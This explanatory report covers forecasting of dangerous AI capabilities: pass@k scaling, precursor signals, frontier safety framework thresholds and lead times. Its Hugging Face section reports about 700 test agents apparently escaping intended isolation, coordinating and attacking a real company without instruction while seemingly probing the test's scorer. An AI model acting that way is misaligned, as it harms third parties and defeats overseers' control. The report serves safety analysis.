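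|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 8.3% | 8 |
| 256 | 22% | 22 |

A test with 100 attempts would probably show nothing for the first two models and then what looks like a sudden ability.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. The best of their four predictions was for a programming test, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. The worst, for guessing film titles from emoji, was 19% too high. Even that error is small compared with a jump from near zero, but the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The target model was 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make them, and had about 2.6 times as much training compute.

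Some abilities also improved faster than the curve predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, progress accelerated as the models grew, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to tell whether progress accelerated. Progress may accelerate because a model contains several ways to solve a task, and one that is weak in small models improves faster than the others and becomes the main one in larger models. This explanation fits the data, but Hu and colleagues consider their test of it superficial.

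The method needs tasks that a computer can mark and that a model can't pass by guessing. It is also expensive for long tasks. Each attempt in AISI's cyber tests cost roughly $10, so at that rate 100,000 attempts at one task would cost about $1 million.

Testers who want to save money by making only a few attempts at each of many tasks need at least two attempts per task to tell whether more attempts would help. Suppose a model solves half of a large set of tasks on a single attempt each. It may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case ten attempts at each would solve almost all of them. Or it may always solve one half and never the other, in which case ten attempts would add nothing. Testers can distinguish these cases by attempting each task a second time, but not by adding more tasks.

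Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, except in special cases, *n* attempts per task don't determine how often a model would succeed with more than *n*, unless the tester assumes something about how difficulty varies between tasks. They used public records of models attempting mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. Given the results of 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate after 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and test. With 64 attempts, the range almost disappeared in one case. This matters for misuse because attackers can keep trying. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), prompts meant to make a model misbehave often fail on a single attempt but can approach a 100% success rate with repetition.

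### Scoring how close a failure came

Partial credit can reveal progress when success is too rare to measure. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess task from BIG-Bench in which a model has to find a move that gives immediate checkmate. Only large models could do it, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at making legal moves. Making legal moves is a precursor in the strictest sense, because every checkmating move is legal. But a model that always plays legally may still be far from finding checkmate, so the partial score doesn't show when that ability will appear.

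Evaluators can also measure how much expert help a model needs to succeed. If an expert picks the best of eight next steps the model suggests, the choice supplies up to three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. A model that needs such a choice at ten points in a task needs up to 30 bits of help, while one that needs it at two points needs up to 6. Both fail without help, but the second is closer to succeeding alone. The measure is especially relevant to misuse because a real attacker could provide the same help. However, it counts all bits equally, even though one choice may be obvious to any programmer and another may require a rare specialist. The result also depends on the expert's skill, so comparing models fairly requires the same experts or a fixed set of hints.

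Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can score it even when it gets no answers right. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show a model a worked solution and record how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. On tests not used to fit the ranking method, the average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on error in predicting web text. In a separate experiment, they forecast a model's accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training compute, with about half the error of other methods.

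For a dangerous capability, the main difficulty is obtaining the worked solution. An expert would have to write out a complete attack or weapon design, which would itself be hazardous to keep. The probability a model gives to that solution also isn't its success rate, since the model may succeed in a way the expert didn't think of. Finally, the probability of a correct answer can itself improve suddenly, as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found on two multiple-choice tests.

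### Training a weaker model on the task

Snell and colleagues wanted to forecast abilities while every available model still scored at chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. It made abilities appear in weaker models than usual, and using more examples made them appear in weaker models still. The method extends this pattern backwards:

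1. Take versions of a small model saved at different points in its training. All of them should perform at about chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each version on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples *D*, find the pretraining loss *E* at which scores start to rise. (Stronger models have lower losses, because they predict text better.)
4. Fit the curve *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*, and extend it down to the handful of examples that would normally appear in a prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

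They made forecasts from models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. To see how far ahead the method worked, they removed the strongest of the small models until the forecasts failed. The lead below compares the compute of the first model that showed the ability with that of the strongest model needed for a successful forecast:

| Test | Lead in training compute |
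|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute grew fourfold every year, these leads would range from about five and a half months to just over a year. That could be enough time to build some safeguards. But the calculation assumes that the developer keeps the same training methods and only adds compute. Snell and colleagues caution that the forecasts may not carry over to models designed or trained differently.

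They also counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is less strict than it sounds. In a second experiment, they predicted when Meta's Llama 2 models would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen at a loss about 0.15 below that model's, which they estimated would require 325 billion parameters, or between 250 and 500 billion allowing for uncertainty. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would make the estimated model size roughly two to three times too large or too small. Many errors in the first experiment were much smaller than 0.1, but nobody can check the APPS forecast without a larger model trained on the same data.

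Fine-tuning may also work less well for the abilities that matter most. A cyberattack combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues suggest that training on a single task may not improve all of them. Developers would also need hundreds of examples of the dangerous task, and the fine-tuned model could be more dangerous than the original.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of a new ability or merely brings out one the model already has. In the second case, a good score after fine-tuning is more a sign of present danger than a forecast, especially for an open-weight model, which anyone with the right data could fine-tune in the same way.

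### Precursors inside the network

The best-understood internal precursor is that of a simple copying skill. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a language model should predict "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, do this together. The *previous-token head* adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record that it followed "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the *induction head* finds the token with that record and makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

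Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, didn't show this jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough for copying, the one-layer models improved too. This is good evidence that the mechanism causes the ability in small models, although the evidence for large ones is mainly correlational. But the induction heads formed in the same window as the improvement, so only the previous-token head could have given any warning.

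Grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones, gives researchers more time to look for internal changes. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. They studied a finished network and found that it represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds the rotations, using only five frequencies. This let them measure the loss at earlier stages of training, both with only those frequencies kept and with only those frequencies removed.

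| Training epochs | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms, while scores on new examples stay low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade, and scores on new examples suddenly rise |

The internal measures changed thousands of epochs before the scores did. But Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to know which frequencies to track, so they explained the jump in hindsight. They also had no rule for deciding when the changes had gone far enough for the jump to begin. They did the analysis largely by hand, and their measures apply only to this kind of task.

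Chen and colleagues interfered with an internal precursor during training to test whether it was necessary. They studied BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These connections formed abruptly, and shortly afterwards the model improved at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

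When they penalised the connections throughout training, the models' grammar didn't suddenly improve. After 100,000 training steps, these models chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for normal models and 50% for guessing. The connections therefore seem necessary for the sudden improvement but not for all grammatical ability. Encouraging the connections didn't raise the final grammar score, and it made the models worse at other tasks.

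Among normally trained models that differed only in their random starting point, those with stronger connections weren't better at grammar. A precursor can therefore be necessary even if its strength does little to predict how good a model will be at the target ability. Developers should not treat a causal experiment as proof that a warning score will work.

### Scoring a warning as a forecast

None of these studies measured how often an internal signal would raise a false alarm, but Howe did for the copying skill, in the strictest test of such forecasts covered here. The study used a fixed level on one measurement to define the alarm and a fixed level on another to define the ability's arrival. A rule could raise only one alarm per training run, and an alarm after the ability arrived did not count.

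In the 30 runs described earlier, Howe compared the formation of the previous-token head with a rule based on the model's overall training loss. The loss rule even had the benefit of the best threshold chosen in hindsight:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the arrival of copying | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both signals put the runs in almost exactly the right order, but the loss rule mostly detected the jump as it was happening, too late to be a useful forecast despite the high correlation. Small early improvements in copying were even less useful because their correlation with the jump's arrival time was about zero. For this skill, partial credit would have shown improvement but not when the jump would come.

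*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a similar problem when language models get stuck repeating themselves. Simple classifiers that read a Mistral model's internal activity detected 99% of these failures, but raised alarms no more often just before a loop began than earlier in the text. The same approach did give warning before most loops in two other models.

Copying arrived at similar times in Howe's 30 runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a guess of 6,525 for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The precursor narrowed the forecast to a window of about 300 steps. Howe set the window using 15 runs, and copying arrived within it in all of the other 15.

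To test whether the rule would work under new conditions, Howe fixed it in advance and tried it once on new runs. The ability arrived within the window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving either the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the network) or the batch size (the amount of text per step) more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability.

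A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the training steps it took for the ability to appear. If the alarm came at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950, with a likely range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule passed a further blind test in all five runs. Nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for a commercial model. If it did, the alarm would give only about nine days' notice of an ability that appeared after 60 days of training.

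### False alarms need runs that cannot succeed

To count false alarms, researchers need training runs in which the ability never appears. Howe created such runs by either removing all repetition from the training text or using a network with only one layer. In the first experiment, the previous-token head didn't form in the runs without repetition, and there were no false alarms.

That result depended on the artificial language, in which looking back at the previous token was useful only for copying. The ten false alarms mentioned earlier came from a second language, where the previous token also helped predict the next one directly, so the head formed whether or not copying was possible.

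Howe removed these false alarms by requiring the previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying to be present at the same time. The early improvement was also unreliable by itself, briefly setting off an alarm too soon in two of ten normal runs. Together, the two signals raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the ten normal runs. The behavioural signal, which was useless for timing in the first language, helped here to show what the head was being used for.

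The appropriate rule for each language raised no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs. By the same arithmetic as for repeated failures, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The blocked runs also covered only the obstacles Howe thought to build, and the results from the second language show how much an overlooked obstacle can matter.

In Howe's experiments on grokking, which used 466 training runs, two warning methods also proved unreliable. One, a rule that gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, failed when the training method changed, because the features that had prevented false alarms no longer behaved in the same way. The other, a signal that appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to respond mostly to the experimenter's changes to the training process. A developer would therefore have to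 retest a warning rule after each change to the training method.

### From small networks to commercial models

Howe recorded predictions before seeing the results, which makes selective reporting less likely, but used a personal code repository rather than an outside registry. The paper is unreviewed, and Howe doesn't claim that the method works for the most advanced models.

Some evidence comes from models that Howe didn't train. In saved versions of three public model families, the largest with about a billion parameters, the previous-token head formed before copying did. In the Pythia models, it had already reached about ten times its starting level after 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was almost absent. By the next saved version, the models could copy well. But copying appeared at the same point in all five sets of Pythia models, so a forecaster could have done equally well by predicting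 the same point for every model. These models confirm the order but can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

To apply the method to hacking or deception, a developer would first have to identify the internal components that the ability needs. Those abilities probably rely on many components that also serve harmless purposes, the situation that caused ten false alarms in ten runs. The developer would then have to repeat training runs to measure the usual gap. Companies typically train their largest model only once, so they would have to use smaller models and assume that the gap scales predictably.

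Blocked runs would be even harder. Removing repetition from an artificial language reliably prevents a model from learning to copy, but a commercial model might still learn to hack after hacking examples are removed from its training data. If AISI is right that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of programming and autonomy, the model could learn much of what it needs from ordinary software work. The developer might then count a correct alarm as false.

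## How much time do warning thresholds buy?

An early sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Developers of the most capable models therefore try to leave a safety buffer between the test result that triggers a warning and the capability that would require stronger safeguards. The number of months this buffer provides depends on how quickly new models improve.

### How scores become triggers

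Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets an alert threshold for each of its Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company bases each threshold on test results, expert judgement and other information. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

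This definition allows for the time between assessments but doesn't mention the time it takes to build safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework, it promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level, but didn't specify how much. The current version doesn't set an interval between tests. The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, and repeats it for later versions only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

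After an alert, the company judges how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold instead. Changing the threshold makes sense when the tests turn out to be too easy, but it also lets a company dismiss an inconvenient alert.

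Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, so a skill that researchers usually treat as a precursor to scheming now triggers its own risk assessments. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier trigger but finds this level vague because it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

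OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. The High threshold can serve as an early warning for Critical, though OpenAI didn't design it for that purpose.

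One checkpoint in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a precursor skill, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stricter security standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint. Anthropic would then start testing for the ability to automate AI research.

The policy didn't fix a success rate for these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of almost five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, so it was either well past the start of the range or far below it, depending on the rate used. Version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of the Risk Reports under certain conditions.

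Companies whose models trail the frontier can use triggers that are easier to test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template with two sets of limits. One set covers general capability, and the other, called pre-hazard thresholds, covers simple tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. If a model reaches any limit, stricter rules take effect. METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, and METR advises setting the limit well below both.

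Under the stricter rules, the company would publish two scores for each danger. The first is the score below which it's confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is its best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. Outsiders could then see how wide the buffer is, at least in test points.

### The lead time a developer needs

A model may cross the alert threshold just after a test. The developer then finds out only at the next test, and still has to finish testing and install safeguards. In the worst case, the buffer is wide enough only if

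lead time > test interval + testing time + time to install safeguards

When the threshold is a time horizon, the lead time follows from the doubling time *D*:

lead time = *D* × log₂(dangerous horizon ÷ alert horizon)

Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 40 hours dangerous and sets the alert at 10 hours. The horizon must double twice to go from the alert to the dangerous level. If the developer tests every six months and takes a month to finish testing and four months to install safeguards, it needs more than 11 months of lead time.

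| Doubling time | Lead time from a 10-hour alert | Compared with 11 months | Alert that would give 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 5 months to spare | 15.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 1.6 months short | 7.9 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months short | 5.9 hours |

The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates for cyber tasks from November 2025 and February 2026, and the third is close to its estimate for software tasks. A developer that set this buffer in November would have found three months later that it was too narrow. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. In the example, testing every three months would cut the requirement to eight months. The buffer would cover that with time to spare if the doubling time were 4.7 months, but would only just cover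 it if the doubling time were four months.

Testing may take longer than a month. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests are quick but often don't fully reveal a model's capabilities, while expert-led tests and studies of human uplift give better evidence but take longer. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial worked for eight weeks.

Mistakes about either horizon also shrink the buffer. If the capability is already dangerous at 20 hours, the lead time falls by half. Poor elicitation can shrink it even more. When AISI allowed the most capable models 20 times as many tokens, their estimated cyber horizon grew sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, which is more than the entire buffer in the example. If the same ratio held, a model with a measured horizon of 6 hours at the lower token limit would be well below the alert threshold, but its horizon would be 42 hours for anyone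 who allowed it 20 times as many tokens.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured its buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model would reach four times the alert level before a test caught it, leaving a 1.5-fold increase before the buffer ran out. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take 9.3 months and a fourfold increase 7.2, so in that case Anthropic would have had about two months to finish testing and install safeguards.

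Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other companies' estimates. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Under METR's template, the company similarly forecasts when it will reach the pre-hazard thresholds and gives an outside auditor new estimates every three to six months. It also estimates how much more training compute its models would need to reach them. Once the stricter rules apply, it repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, and sooner if a new model uses four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Before scaling up a leading model, it must also convince a third party that the larger model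 won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards.

Forecasts like these make the buffer easier to check, because a government can compare the expected date with the company's schedule for building safeguards. But the dates are only as reliable as the trends they are based on. Progress also comes in steps, and the jump on AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that a single new model can cross an entire buffer.

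A developer that runs out of time can still pause training or delay the model's release. Under METR's template, the company stops developing its most advanced models if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting an evaluation. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

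A pause by one company does less good if its rivals carry on, so promising to pause without exceptions might have sacrificed Anthropic's position for little benefit. But the promise to pause also provided protection if the buffer turned out to be too small. A company that doesn't expect to pause needs a wider buffer, which at the current rate of progress means setting its warning threshold much lower.

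### OpenAI's cyber designations

OpenAI's cyber record provides real dates to compare with these calculations. The capture-the-flag scores come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on capture-the-flag challenges |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI warns that upcoming models may reach High |
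| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| 11–13 July 2026 | Agents in an OpenAI evaluation attack Hugging Face |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |

The public warning came 57 days before the High designation, and the November score came at most about three months before it. Neither interval would be long enough for a developer that starts work on safeguards only after seeing such a sign. OpenAI was already working on access controls, monitoring, training against harmful requests and tests by outside specialists when it issued the warning.

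It is also unclear what OpenAI could have learned in advance from the November score. An alarm set anywhere between 28% and 76% would have gone off only for the second of these two models, so the scores can't show whether 30% or 70% would have been the better choice. The score also had little room left to rise. The odds of solving a challenge grew more than eightfold between August and November, and at that pace the score would have been about 96% in February and above 99% in May, too close to 100% to separate a High model from a Critical one.

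Treating High as an alert for Critical gives a lead time of 208 days, or just under seven months. That is about four months less than the developer in the example needs. OpenAI's response suggests that it was short of time. It began to introduce stricter security while developing Astra, including isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. In August it paused all activities involving Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security, so some work on a possibly Critical model must have gone ahead without meeting them.

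These are the dates of OpenAI's decisions, which may not match when the capabilities emerged. GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of High, since OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution. Astra probably had its cyber skills for some time before OpenAI was confident enough to classify it. The true lead time between the two levels could therefore have been longer or shorter than seven months.

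### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened between the two designations. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of cyber skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

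OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. Astra became the company's first Critical model only in September, so the models involved were rated High at most at the time.

The attack came five months after the first High designation and almost four weeks before OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of a Critical model. The agents had broken into a real company without being instructed to, which resembles part of OpenAI's description of Critical. One explanation is that OpenAI had underrated the models, in which case its thresholds produced a miss. Another is that Hugging Face was less well protected than the targets OpenAI had in mind. Hundreds of agents working together may also do things that none of them can do alone, so a test of single agents could be accurate for each one and still underestimate the group.

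The incident also exposed a gap in the High level. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a High model to be ready before release, but this harm occurred during an internal test. A buffer timed to the release offers little protection against harm before it, as Barnett and Thiergart had warned. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### Google's alerts

At least two Google DeepMind models have reached the company's alert threshold for cyber skills. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached it but not the critical level, so the company ran additional tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had stronger cyber skills but also stayed below the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

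The company defines an alert as a sign that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reach it in that time, so the first alert was a false alarm in the short term, though it may have been a correct warning over a longer period. In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards against cyberattack and weapons misuse (*Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that the company could not rule out that its new model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level for cyberattack.

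That is a gap of ten to eleven months, and stronger safeguards arrived during it, which is how an alert is supposed to work. If an earlier Gemini model had already set off the alert, the gap would be longer. But Google DeepMind hasn't declared that any of these models reached the critical level, so there is still no completed case on record of an alert coming before a model reached that level. The October wording is especially hard to evaluate because any model that sets off an alert may by definition be getting close to the critical level, so being unable to rule out that Argon is "approaching" it adds little information.

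The company used the same wording for two other thresholds, the critical level for biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the presentation of the thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also sees a wider trend of companies running many tests and then making an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him, but he objects that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

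### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

All three companies now take precautions against capabilities they can't rule out. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it was "unable to rule out the need" for them, according to a statement quoted in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). OpenAI took a similar approach to biology that year and later to cyberattacks.

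Precursor tests lead naturally to this practice. Once a model passes all of them, the evaluator can no longer use them as evidence that it's safe, but still has no proof that it's dangerous. The developer then has to act without knowing whether it's dangerous, or wait for slower, more realistic tests.

Acting early is easy to justify when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, precautionary safeguards are worthwhile when

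*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever *p* is above about 2%. Developers also have a practical reason for caution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set and test.

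The two clearest cases turned out differently. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical status 25 days after raising the possibility, so that alarm was correct by the company's own judgement. Hong and colleagues' biology trial used models from the period when companies were adding precautionary safeguards, and it did not settle whether the biology alarm was false, early or correct.

False alarms also cause harm. Stronger safeguards can block legitimate biologists and security researchers, which is why Google says it trained Gemini 3.6 Flash to keep refusals of beneficial requests to a minimum. Tighter security slows a company's own research. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff and governments to ignore the next warning.

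Whether a company can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as its model, since a few failed attempts rule out very little. If a company can't rule out the danger for any of its new models, the designation no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Applying the safeguards to every new model may still be sensible, but the company then needs harder tests to detect when a model is approaching the next threshold. OpenAI was in this position after February 2026, when it needed to tell a High model from a Critical one and its capture-the-flag challenges were close to the limit of what they could measure.

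Competition complicates the response to a warning even when the warning is correct. Google DeepMind argues that many safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may therefore consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own model would then add less risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest.

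The GovAI critic mainly objects that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts will take part, what information they will receive or who can block a release. OpenAI promised more for Astra, saying it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to assess the model's cyber skills before release. Outside assessors can check whether a company has interpreted its test results fairly, but a late assessment can't recover the months lost because the alert threshold was set too high.
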